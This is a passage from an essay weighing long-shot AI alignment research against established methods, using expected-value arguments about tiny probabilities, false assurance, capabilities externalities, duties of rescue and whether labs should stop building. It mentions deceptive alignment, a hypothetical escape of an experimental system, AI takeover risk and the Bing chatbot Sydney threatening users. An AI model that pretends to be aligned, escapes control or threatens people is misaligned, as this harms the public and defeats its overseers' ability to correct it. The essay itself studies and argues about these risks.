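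The mugger's argument depends on fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or to research on an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to an enormous number of blissful lives in the distant future. Fanaticism implies that the donor should fund the research if the number of lives is large enough.

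One way to avoid this is to cap how much value can count, so that each extra life adds less when many good lives have already been lived. But the importance of saving someone today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd that a donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. This looks like a good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, but the chance of getting them is about 2 in 10²².

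A theory is "reckless" if it always recommends accepting a slightly lower probability in exchange for a vastly larger benefit, and "timid" if it rejects such a trade at some point. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas consider all three options unpleasant, and it is hard to disagree.

Some philosophers accept a form of timidity and recommend ignoring very small chances. Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, Petra Kosonen finds a serious problem with the proposal, which is that people who treat small probabilities as zero can be led through a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves them worse off for certain.

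Ignoring small chances would also excuse recklessness. A lab that ignored any chance below 1 in 10,000 could ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance that its product would kill everyone, which amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. British law requires employers to reduce the risk of fatal accidents where they reasonably can, even though the Health and Safety Executive puts a worker's annual risk of one below 1 in 100,000.

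### Where the problem begins

Philosophers who would ignore small chances disagree about where to set the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought nobody worried about. Monton sets it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| L yields a working method in time | 1 in 50 |
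| L prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 2,500 |
| The extra work on M prevents the catastrophe | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Buffon's cut-off | 1 in 10,000 |
| One researcher's year on L prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 50,000 |
| Monton's cut-off | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

L's 2% chance of success is far above both cut-offs, and so is its chance of preventing the catastrophe. Christiano's estimate for ARC, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points (1 in 250) in the risk of an AI takeover, is higher than L's chance of preventing the catastrophe. A cut-off high enough to exclude L based on that chance, such as 1 in 1,000, would also exclude the extra work on M.

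Pascal's mugging is suspicious partly because the probability is so small and partly because the mugger can invent whatever prize his argument needs. The case for L over M doesn't need an enormous prize, because L is better however many lives are at stake. Counting trillions of future people would matter only in comparing L with something of another kind, such as profit or bed nets.

A commenter on the *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* post draws a similar line. If the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000, and humanity were likely to die out within a few centuries anyway, the commenter would abandon expected-value reasoning and start again. But they put the chance closer to 1 in 10, so the objection to tiny probabilities does not apply.

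That 1 in 10 is for everybody's combined efforts, and one person's share may be far smaller. If each of the 20 researchers contributes equally, one researcher's year on L has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The chance is even lower if somebody else would have done the work anyway. If there were a 50% chance that another lab would otherwise develop L just as quickly, the first lab's work would reduce the risk by only 0.02 points, which is less than the reduction from extra work on M if nobody else would do that work.

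Under Buffon's cut-off, each researcher could ignore L while the lab could not. This seems wrong, because the lab's project consists of what the researchers do. Kosonen describes a similar case in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it, although together they would probably succeed. If 100,000 independent systems each had a 1 in 20,000 chance, the chance of at least one hit would be over 99%. Anyone who ignores small chances should therefore consider the group's combined chance of success before dismissing a single contribution.

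The argument doesn't imply that every contribution is worthwhile. If 99,999 systems have already fired, the last one is very unlikely to make a difference. A researcher joining L should likewise ask how much one more person would add, which could be more or less than an equal share. The first person with a rare skill may make the project possible, while the thirtieth may only slow it down by adding meetings.

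### Playing to your outs

In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Someone who can win only by drawing an ace should play as if the next card will be an ace, since nothing they do matters otherwise. Some people reason the same way about alignment. They think that if the problem is very hard, humanity is doomed whatever researchers do, so researchers should act as if it is easy.

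The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake objects that this leaves out half of the calculation. She argues that researchers should multiply the probability that alignment is hard by what they could achieve if it is, do the same for the case where it is easy, and compare the two results. Leake thinks the hard case is likely enough, and her plan for it workable enough, that she should continue with the plan instead of taking refuge in a false belief.

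Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard. One project would reduce the risk by 1 point, but only if alignment is easy. Another would reduce it by 0.5 points, but only if alignment is hard. Their expected reductions are 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the second is better. A researcher who assumed that alignment was easy would choose the first. If the second project would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points in the hard case, its expected reduction would be 0.08 points, and the first would be better. Assuming that alignment is easy therefore leads to the right choice only when researchers can do little in the hard case.

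The card player knows which cards remain and which ones would save her, but researchers may overlook some of the ways to succeed, or count on one that doesn't exist. General preparation, such as training people who could work on several approaches, may therefore be worth more than committing everything to one hoped-for breakthrough.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, adds that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet a new obstacle, they assume it away too, because they think they are doomed otherwise. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 0.8%. He also thinks that schemes based on such reasoning are usually harmful and take resources from work on the problem as it is.

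A lab can pursue L without this self-deception, because the calculation counts L's benefit only in the 2% of cases in which it works. The lab goes wrong if it ignores the other 98% when making its other plans, for example by releasing a system on the assumption that L will be ready in time.

### Counting improvements in the odds

Yudkowsky has proposed another way to think about small chances, for people who believe that humanity is almost certain to be destroyed. He suggests measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of destruction. Each doubling of the odds counts as one "bit" of what he calls dignity, so doubling a tiny chance of survival counts as progress even though the chance stays close to zero and the effort may seem pointless.

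On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is a gain of about 1 bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% is a gain of about 0.06 bits. Both add one percentage point, so the two gains have the same expected value.

The proposal appeared on April Fools' Day, and Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* expresses doubt about how seriously to take it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish questions the attitude more than the measure. He finds the idea of dying with dignity depressing and demotivating, and doubts it would help him improve the odds.

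The measure has a good rationale. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,024, and ten projects would each double them. The first project raises the chance of survival from about 0.1% to 0.2%, which hardly seems worth doing. The tenth raises it from 33% to 50%. But the order is arbitrary, and the last project could not have achieved as much without the others. Counting each doubling as one bit gives the projects equal credit. The example also shows why a project that looks worthless by itself may be valuable if others are likely to succeed.

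However, counting bits can lead to the wrong choice between projects. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Project A would help only in the first case, raising the chance to 2%, and project B only in the second, raising it to 60%. In expectation, A adds half a percentage point to the chance of survival and B adds five. But A is worth about 0.5 bits on average and B only about 0.3, so someone who counted bits would choose A, even though B adds ten times as much to the chance of survival.

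The two measures agree in the worked case. L and M both start from a 90% chance of survival, and the odds rise whenever the probability does, so 90.04% is better than 90.03% on both. Counting bits might encourage researchers whose work seems hopeless, but it gives them no reason to prefer a long shot with a lower expected value than the alternative.

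## Counting the costs and dangers of the attempt

The comparison between L and M has so far assumed that trying L does no harm, but research can do damage whether it fails or succeeds. L leads M by only 0.04 percentage points to 0.03, so even a small harm could reverse the result.

### Researchers, computing power and time

The most certain drawback of L is that its researchers give up other work. The calculation already accounts for this, because it compares L with M. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for more scrutiny of the opportunity costs of particular approaches, but a lab that attempts this will find few figures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger from AI. M's 0.03 points are therefore as much a guess as L's 2%, even though M is the more familiar option.

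Computing power is easier to overlook than staff. Writing proofs takes hardly any, but training hundreds of experimental models could leave M's researchers waiting for machines. In that case, a lab that counts only researcher-years will underestimate the resources L needs.

Delay matters because risk accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance each month that it happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Suppose that more work on M would cut the monthly hazard from 0.01 to 0.00995, and that moving researchers to L delays that reduction by six months. The delay adds about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which equals M's entire value in the worked case. A lab that calculated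 M's value this way has already counted the delay and should not subtract it again.

A race between developers makes people and time scarcer for safety research. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), developers who race spend less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers have less time to study systems at that level. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety.

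Automation may instead reduce what the lab gives up by moving people to L. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on ten known alignment failures that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, with 28 experienced human researchers as a comparison. The results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which describes most long shots. But if AI systems can do much of what 20 more researcher-years would have added to M, the loss is less than 0.03 points.

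### Findings that make systems more capable

Safety research can also help developers build more capable systems, which may cause dangerous ones to arrive sooner. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these side effects "capabilities externalities". For example, pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a huge amount of general data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of safety. A researcher who reported only the safety measures might seem to have reduced risk even if total risk had increased. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report both effects, and preferably to look for methods that don't improve general capabilities.

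*The Expertise Problem* (2022) concerns reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then use its predictions to train another. The paper presents better reward models as a contribution to safety, but is unusually frank in conceding that they may hasten the arrival of dangerous systems and allow people with less expertise to train such systems.

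Avoiding all such side effects could make a method useless in practice. A "safety tax" is the extra expense or lost performance that comes with using a safe method, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. AE Studio avoids this tax by preferring methods that also improve capability, but the improvement could make the next system more dangerous. A lab therefore has to measure both effects, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends doing so in conditions as close as possible to real use. For instance, a design that reasons in language people can read may be safer but slower, so the lab needs to measure both differences.

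Some safety properties improve as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) advises researchers to work on the properties that do not, and developers to claim improved safety only when the improvement exceeds what general progress would have brought. If L targets a property that will improve in the next generation of models regardless, it has almost no marginal value even if it succeeds.

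The worked case includes no figure for these externalities, but a small one would matter. If there were a 5% chance that work on L produced a finding that raised the risk by 0.2 points, the expected increase in risk would be 0.01 points, which would exactly cancel L's lead over M.

Successful alignment research can also be dangerous, because a system that reliably does what its user intends is more useful to a malicious user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a similar worry about governments and companies that want to control what models tell people, but it opposes halting alignment research because misaligned systems are dangerous too. In the worked case, these effects count toward the 8% risk that remains if L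 works. If wider misuse raised that figure to 8.5%, L's lead would disappear.

### False assurance

A failed approach is most dangerous when people don't notice that it has failed and release a system they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

This mistake is easy to make because safety is hard to demonstrate. A researcher can show that a system is able to do something by getting it to do it, but to show that it is safe, she needs evidence that it will not do certain things, even when people provoke it or conditions change. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that the 0.1% of cases in which a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%. If the system handled a million requests a day, it would fail a thousand times a day, and an adversary might be able to cause more failures.

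A result can also change behaviour well beyond the lab that produced it. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on understanding and controlling what happens inside a model, warns in its own risk assessment that people may worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that developers or countries may race harder as a result. Even if the method works as described, it could have this effect if people overestimate how much of the problem it solves.

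In the worked case, there is a 1% chance that L fails but people trust it, which would raise the risk from 10% to 12%. The expected cost is

0.01 × (12 − 10) = 0.02 percentage points.

L's expected benefit therefore falls from 0.04 to 0.02 points, which makes M the better option at 0.03. The break-even probability rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, above L's 2% chance of success. But the result depends heavily on a figure that nobody could estimate with much confidence.

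| Chance that L fails but people trust it | Net reduction in risk from L | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 points | L is better than M |
| 0.5% | 0.03 points | L and M are equal |
| 1% | 0.02 points | M is better than L |
| 2% | 0 | L does no good on balance |
| 3% | −0.02 points | L makes a catastrophe more likely |

The lab should apply the same test to M. People already use M and have reasons to want it to work, so further research could increase their trust in M more than it improves M's reliability. If M's benefit of 0.03 points doesn't account for this, and 20 more researcher-years would raise the chance of the same kind of misplaced trust by half a percentage point, the benefit falls to 0.02 points and the two options are equal again.

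Combining approaches can also give a lab false confidence. Suppose two safety methods each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together only 1% of the time, but if the failures have the same cause, both fail together 10% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers shared failures much more worrying than failures specific to one technique, because developers often rely on several layers of protection. If a long-shot method shares the weaknesses of an existing one, adding it could lead a lab to believe its system is ten times safer when it is no safer.

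### Results that land close to the target

An approach that nearly works can be worse than one that fails completely. A system that has learned nothing about human welfare might kill people as a side effect, while one that has learned to keep people alive, but not that their suffering matters, might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

A small mistake in a nearly correct design can also reverse its effect. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported that a bug had flipped the sign of the reward while they trained a language model on human preferences. The model still produced fluent text, but it learned to write the sexually explicit material that human raters had marked as worst. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. This did no serious harm, but the system could go wrong in this way only because it had a detailed measure of what people dislike.

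Rules can also leave gaps. A system that strictly refused to kill anyone might still be willing to imprison people. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that systems built to follow duty-based moral theories might pose distinctive risks, beyond the risk that developers fail to align them fully.

If a near miss would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe in the worked case, a 1 in 25,000 chance of one would cancel L's 0.04-point benefit. Nobody can estimate such a chance reliably, and a critic could rule out almost any project by imagining a bad enough outcome. So the worry deserves weight mainly when someone can describe how a particular design would produce the outcome, such as through a reward that a single error could reverse. Developers can then often change the design.

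### Worley's case for missing good ideas

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) argues that when choosing research approaches, alignment researchers should, other things being equal, prefer missing an approach that would have worked (a false negative) to trusting one that will fail (a false positive). Worley expects most outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be close to either complete success or existential catastrophe. He thinks that a false negative only delays safe AGI, while a false positive leads people to build unsafe AGI by accident.

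Worley notes that researchers who try more ideas they consider unlikely to work will have fewer false negatives but more false positives, which directly challenges the pursuit of long shots.

However, he uses "false positive" in two senses. In his paper's abstract, it means pursuing a research programme that will unexpectedly fail, but in the introduction it means believing that a scheme will work when it won't. Pursuing a failed programme takes up years of researchers' time. It can cause a catastrophe only if somebody also believes in it and builds or releases a system because of that belief.

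The worked case shows the difference:

| | L works | L does not work |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on L | 8% risk | 12% risk |
| People do not rely on L | 10% risk | 10% risk |

If L doesn't work, researchers can spend years on it and the risk stays at 10% as long as nobody relies on it. Rejecting a working method and relying on a broken one are equally bad here, since each leaves the risk 2 percentage points higher than it could have been. So relying on L reduces the risk whenever L is more likely to work than not.

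Worley has a much larger asymmetry in mind. Suppose relying on L would cut the risk from 10% to 8% if L works but raise it to 30% if L is broken. People should then rely on L only if the evidence makes it at least 91% likely to work. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before releasing a system, but a much weaker reason not to start the research, since nobody could reach 91% without it.

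The claim that false negatives do little harm also depends on everyone waiting until they have a method that works. If other developers would build AGI anyway, missing the one approach that would have made it safe could lead to the same catastrophe.

Worley departs from his rule when the cautious choice looks hopeless. He asks whether researchers should assume that AGI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't is less likely to produce false positives, because methods that deal only with algorithms and behaviour should work whether or not it has one. But he thinks such methods will probably fail, since a system trained to score well on a measure of human values tends to drift away from the values themselves. He therefore recommends assuming that AGI will have a mind, despite the higher risk of false positives. Even readers who doubt his view of those methods can accept that a low risk of false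 positives matters little if the cautious option has almost no chance of success.

### Trying an idea without coming to rely on it

The distinction between pursuing an approach and believing in it protects people only if labs can maintain it. Researchers who spend years on L may become attached to it, and managers with a finished product have a financial reason to accept an encouraging result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race to build a new system. If they do not bear all the losses from misalignment, they may shift investment from safety to performance to improve their chance of being first. Such a developer may use even weak evidence that L works as an excuse to go ahead.

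Choosing among approaches makes the problem worse. Worley describes the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best among many is usually worse than it looks, even if the estimates are unbiased on average. A lab that tries several approaches and adopts the one with the best results will often pick one that was lucky in its tests.

Pursuing fifty independent long shots gives a 64% chance of at least one success, but it also raises the risk that one will fail and still win people's trust. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

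A lab can make the mistake less likely, for example by leaving the decision to release a system to people who did not develop L and will not profit from the release. But the 1% in the worked case depends on how the lab behaves, which makes it difficult to say what the lab ought to do. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) discuss Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book. If he accepts, he will never write the review, although he could. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. Others object that this excuses him too easily, because he could accept and write it.

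A lab that expects to misuse an encouraging result from L is in a similar position. Given how it will actually behave, it may do better to choose M. But it would be strange to accept the lab's own recklessness as a full excuse for not choosing L. If it could prevent the misplaced trust with reasonable effort, L would be worth 0.04 points again, and the lab would be to blame for making L the worse option. The excuse is stronger when the danger comes from competitors the lab can't control, who might respond to its results by speeding up their own work.

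### The climb to Armageddon

Worley worries about safety methods that don't work. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that methods that work for a while can be dangerous too. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because it would only make her fall from higher up.

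Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

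It follows that people should not provide safety measures that make something more dangerous later. The argument does not apply to measures without this effect, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

An optimist would reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that these measures must work almost perfectly, whereas damage can be done without precision. Even if safety and danger stayed roughly in balance, a lapse would eventually cause a disaster, and the later it came, the worse the disaster would be.

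Others would try to soften the fall, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues think damage is harder to undo than to prevent, just as a ripple in a pond is harder to cancel than to make. They concede, though, that fixing handles to the cliff might be a good idea. The climber would get higher, but she could also grab a handle as she fell, so her expected injury might be smaller.

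A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. People might learn from a serious accident, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If someone can save only the village, doing so is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that AI safety measures, unlike saving the village, may change later events. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and a fatal system may arrive sooner.

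The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend further reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, but these reasons could justify pessimism without justifying certainty. A safety measure with a 50% chance of preventing failure altogether lowers the expected harm as long as a delayed failure would be less than twice as bad as an earlier one.

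A safety measure that is unlikely to work is hard to justify if it could make failure worse. One with a 2% chance of preventing failure is worth having only if it makes the remaining failures no more than about 2% worse. Cappelen and colleagues consider the argument that even measures with an extremely low probability of success are justified, because any chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth taking. They reject it because the harm from failing may grow faster than the benefit of succeeding.

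Unlike the chalk, L doesn't postpone a failure if its main assumption is false and people recognise this, because it then doesn't help anybody build or release a more powerful system. The chalk is more like iterative alignment, which makes today's models reliable enough to sell but could stop working when they become much more capable. The argument therefore counts more heavily against M than against L, unless people wrongly trust L.

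Readers of a forum post of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract raised other objections. One pointed out that the main safety measure some critics of AI want is a pause, which would keep systems from becoming more powerful and so contradict the third premise. Another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. If they will continue regardless, forgoing alignment research may not make AI systems fail any sooner.

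Whether a safety measure backfires can also depend on its details. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, companies that create general-purpose AI and companies that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard can backfire if it applies only to the companies that adapt the AI, but appropriate standards for both groups can improve safety and performance. This result concerns regulation in a simplified market, but it is a reason to examine how a particular measure would change people's behaviour before concluding that safety work in general does harm.

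### Possible wrongs to AI systems

Alignment researchers create, test, alter and delete AI systems. If some of these systems have interests, the research may wrong them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. The company puts her in fake situations to see whether she would betray humanity, erases her memory and adjusts her mind until she behaves as it wants.

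They identify ten possible wrongs: creating Emma for the company's purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her without consent, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice. She may also be harmed in ways that humans cannot imagine because her mind differs from theirs.

Bradley and Saad object that good treatment doesn't usually cancel a wrong, so the company may not justify harming Emma by giving her enough pleasure to make up for it. Someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once helped her get a larger pay rise. Benefits to a later copy of Emma also do nothing for the copies the company has deleted.

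The company might reply that an unaligned Emma would be a greater evil, or that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise win the race. Bradley and Saad answer that arguing this way about competitors helps to create the race. They also doubt that the company can plead self-defence against a danger it created. They don't claim that the harm could never be justified, and their answers don't show that.

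Emma is more clearly a candidate for moral concern than a language model is. Bradley and Saad cite a 2023 report in which Butlin and colleagues found no conscious AI systems at the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building systems that meet their indicators of consciousness. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would mean her treatment needs justification. In the last stage of testing, Emma's copies live through about 10 billion subjective years. A 1% chance makes that 100 million expected years of human-like life, much of it spent being treated in ways that would be seriously wrong if the subject were a person.

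The research that causes most concern may also keep developers from wrongly concluding that a system is aligned. To find out whether a system is only pretending to be aligned, they may have to deceive it about whether it is being tested. A rule against deceiving AI systems would make such pretence harder to detect, and people could die as a result.

The risk of harming AI systems differs greatly between approaches. ARC's mathematical work on explaining neural networks doesn't have to involve creating large numbers of advanced agents, while another programme might train, test and delete millions of them. Bradley and Saad suggest funding research into AI consciousness, prohibiting certain architectures, and introducing taxes and legal protections. A lab could begin by using systems with fewer signs of consciousness wherever it could answer the same research question with them.

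### When a danger makes the attempt impermissible

Opportunity cost makes L less worthwhile, but it doesn't make the research wrong in itself. If 20 researchers would reduce the risk more by working on M, the lab has a reason to choose M, and perhaps a duty to. But if one of them studied L at weekends, nobody would have grounds to object. False assurance and capabilities externalities also make L less worthwhile without making it wrong in itself, as long as the attempt still reduces the overall risk.

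The situation is different when the attempt increases the overall risk. In the worked case, this happens if the chance of false assurance exceeds 2%. The lab would then be endangering people who never agreed to it, and could not claim that they were safer on balance. If the lab can prevent the false assurance by not relying on L to justify releasing a system, it should do that and may continue the research. If it can't, for instance because publishing the idea would predictably lead others to take the risk, it should keep the results private or stop.

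Some experiments are dangerous to run, whatever anyone concludes from them. Suppose researchers can test L only by building a powerful system that has a 0.05% chance of escaping and causing the catastrophe. That risk exceeds L's expected benefit of 0.04 percentage points, so on these numbers they must not run the experiment. If the risk were 0.03%, there would be a net gain of 0.01 percentage points, but it is doubtful that a private company may impose such a risk on everybody for that gain.

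An experiment that reduces the risk to humans could also be impermissible if it seriously wrongs AI systems. People do not usually accept that researchers may torture one person to make others slightly safer, and a system with interests like a person's seems to deserve similar protection. This constraint is weaker today because it is uncertain whether current systems have interests at all, and preventing a large enough catastrophe might override it. Where researchers can test the same idea on paper or with a small model, they can pursue L without running the impermissible experiment.

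## Deciding who owes the attempt

A long-shot research approach can be worth trying even when no particular lab has to try it. Philosophers usually study who has to help by considering cases of rescue, and in some of these the chance of success is about as low.

The Philosophers' Magazine describes a child drowning in deep, turbulent water. Anyone who dives in has a one in ten chance of saving the child and a one in five chance of surviving. A passer-by has a good excuse for staying on the bank. A lifeguard responsible for that stretch of shore has taken on a more demanding duty and may have no excuse.

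The passer-by's excuse comes mainly from the danger to himself. Even a lifeguard might reasonably refuse to dive at these odds, since on average the attempt would save a tenth of a life and lose four-fifths of one. But if the passer-by could throw a rope from the bank with the same one-in-ten chance of success, he would clearly have to throw it. A lab that tries L usually risks only money and staff time, so it is much more like the man with the rope.

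### Bystanders, professionals and institutions

In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) distinguish the duties of individuals, professionals and institutions. They write about medicine, but the distinction also helps show what a lab owes.

Someone who can prevent serious harm to another person with minimal sacrifice has a duty to do so. Rulli and Millum think bioethicists have not settled how demanding this duty is or how many cases it covers. Suppose a man can save a child on a railway track only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must, although the sacrifice is far from minimal. But there are so many ways to save lives with a small sacrifice that a duty to take all of them would leave people little time or money for anything else.

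For a rich company, the harder problem is the number of cases where it could help. It can easily afford 20 researcher-years for L, but it could also afford to treat thousands of malaria patients or try a dozen other approaches, and the duty of easy rescue gives it no reason to choose L over these.

Rulli and Millum reject limiting the duty of rescue to identifiable victims, as some people would. That limit would exclude everyone a lab might save, since nobody knows who they are. Rulli and Millum think "identifiable" victims are just the ones whose need catches our attention, which is no reason to favour them. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* defends a narrower duty, under which the rescuer must normally be physically close to the victim. Closeness usually means that only the rescuer can help, that the two people confront each other directly, and that the victim is within a space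 over which the rescuer claims some control. If this is right, a lab has a reason to protect billions of strangers but no duty of rescue towards them, and any duty to protect them must have another basis.

The obligation to make the attempt might come from a professional role. Firefighters must accept dangers that others may avoid, and doctors must give emergency help even when off duty. According to Rulli and Millum, these duties rest on a profession's history, an implicit contract with society and each member's choice to join. They cover only the profession's own field, so a lifeguard has no special duty to people in burning buildings.

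AI development is too young to have a comparable tradition, so the best argument for a professional duty is that some companies have volunteered for the role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks and has tried to make companies compete on safety. A company that attracts staff and public trust in this way has taken on part of a lifeguard's job. But by this argument, a rival that never promised anything would have no such duty, and it would be odd if companies could avoid responsibility by showing no interest in safety.

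A professional's duty can also differ from her institution's. In 1987, seven-year-old Coby Howard died of leukaemia after Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Rulli and Millum think the state might have been justified, because funding other treatments would have been fairer to the whole population it served, but that a doctor of such a patient might still have been justified in pressing for the transplant. Similarly, a researcher who believes in L may be right to argue for it even if her lab is right to choose M.

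### Rescuers who caused the danger

The passer-by and the lifeguard played no part in the child's fall into the water, but frontier labs help create the risk that alignment research is meant to reduce. If a careless driver knocks a cyclist into a canal, most people would expect him to give up more and risk more to rescue the cyclist than a stranger would. This kind of duty comes from helping to create the danger, so it applies even to a lab that has never promised anything about safety.

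Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first, and they can refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies are taking a greater and less well understood risk with the lives of eight billion people, and have asked hardly any of them.

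He admits that the medical idea of informed consent does not transfer easily, because giving every person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. He thinks companies need democratic consent instead, which would require elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. No lab has such consent today, so a lab that goes ahead anyway owes the public more than a business whose customers knowingly accepted the danger.

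Causing the danger also limits what a lab may do instead of trying L. A donor may choose bed nets over L, but the driver may not leave the cyclist in the canal and donate the price of a new suit to a hospital, even if the donation would save more people. For the same reason, a lab cannot justify neglecting alignment by pointing to the diseases its models may help to cure. It may still choose M over L, because both reduce the risk it is helping to create.

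How much a lab owes presumably depends on how much of the risk it creates. A start-up that adapts another company's model adds less risk than the company that trained it. But a large lab still owes something even if four others are equally responsible.

### Stopping instead of trying

A lab could also reduce the risk by not building. Suppose that if the lab in the worked case stopped, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 10% to 9%, because other labs would carry on. That reduction would still be 25 times the 0.04 percentage points from L. If a more careless rival took the lab's place, the risk might instead rise to 10.5%, and continuing would be safer. These figures are invented and leave out the benefits of AI, but they show why the choice between L and M can matter much less than the decision whether to build.

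Häggström concludes that it is impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds that alignment research has served as an excuse for building it. According to the supplement, people who wanted to start AI companies in 2015 argued that nobody could solve alignment without AI systems to study. Those systems now exist and contain enough to occupy researchers for decades, so the supplement tells executives who built AI in order to study it that they "can stop pushing." For example, nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users.

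The supplement's inference that those who kept pushing were never building AI just to solve alignment seems hasty. A company might sincerely believe that its rivals would build with less care, or that more capable systems will fail in ways that today's don't. But the supplement is right that much alignment research needs no new system. If researchers can pursue L using existing models, its promise is no reason to build the next one.

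Amodei defends building AI by arguing that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He now wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees that companies should pace development. Amodei does not want a halt, however, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

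Both sides therefore agree that researchers have plenty to study already. They disagree about what would happen if a careful lab stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. When many companies can build powerful AI, it therefore matters a great deal how they do it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because although Amodei gives a good reason to think that careful work lowers the risk, the remaining risk could still be far too high.

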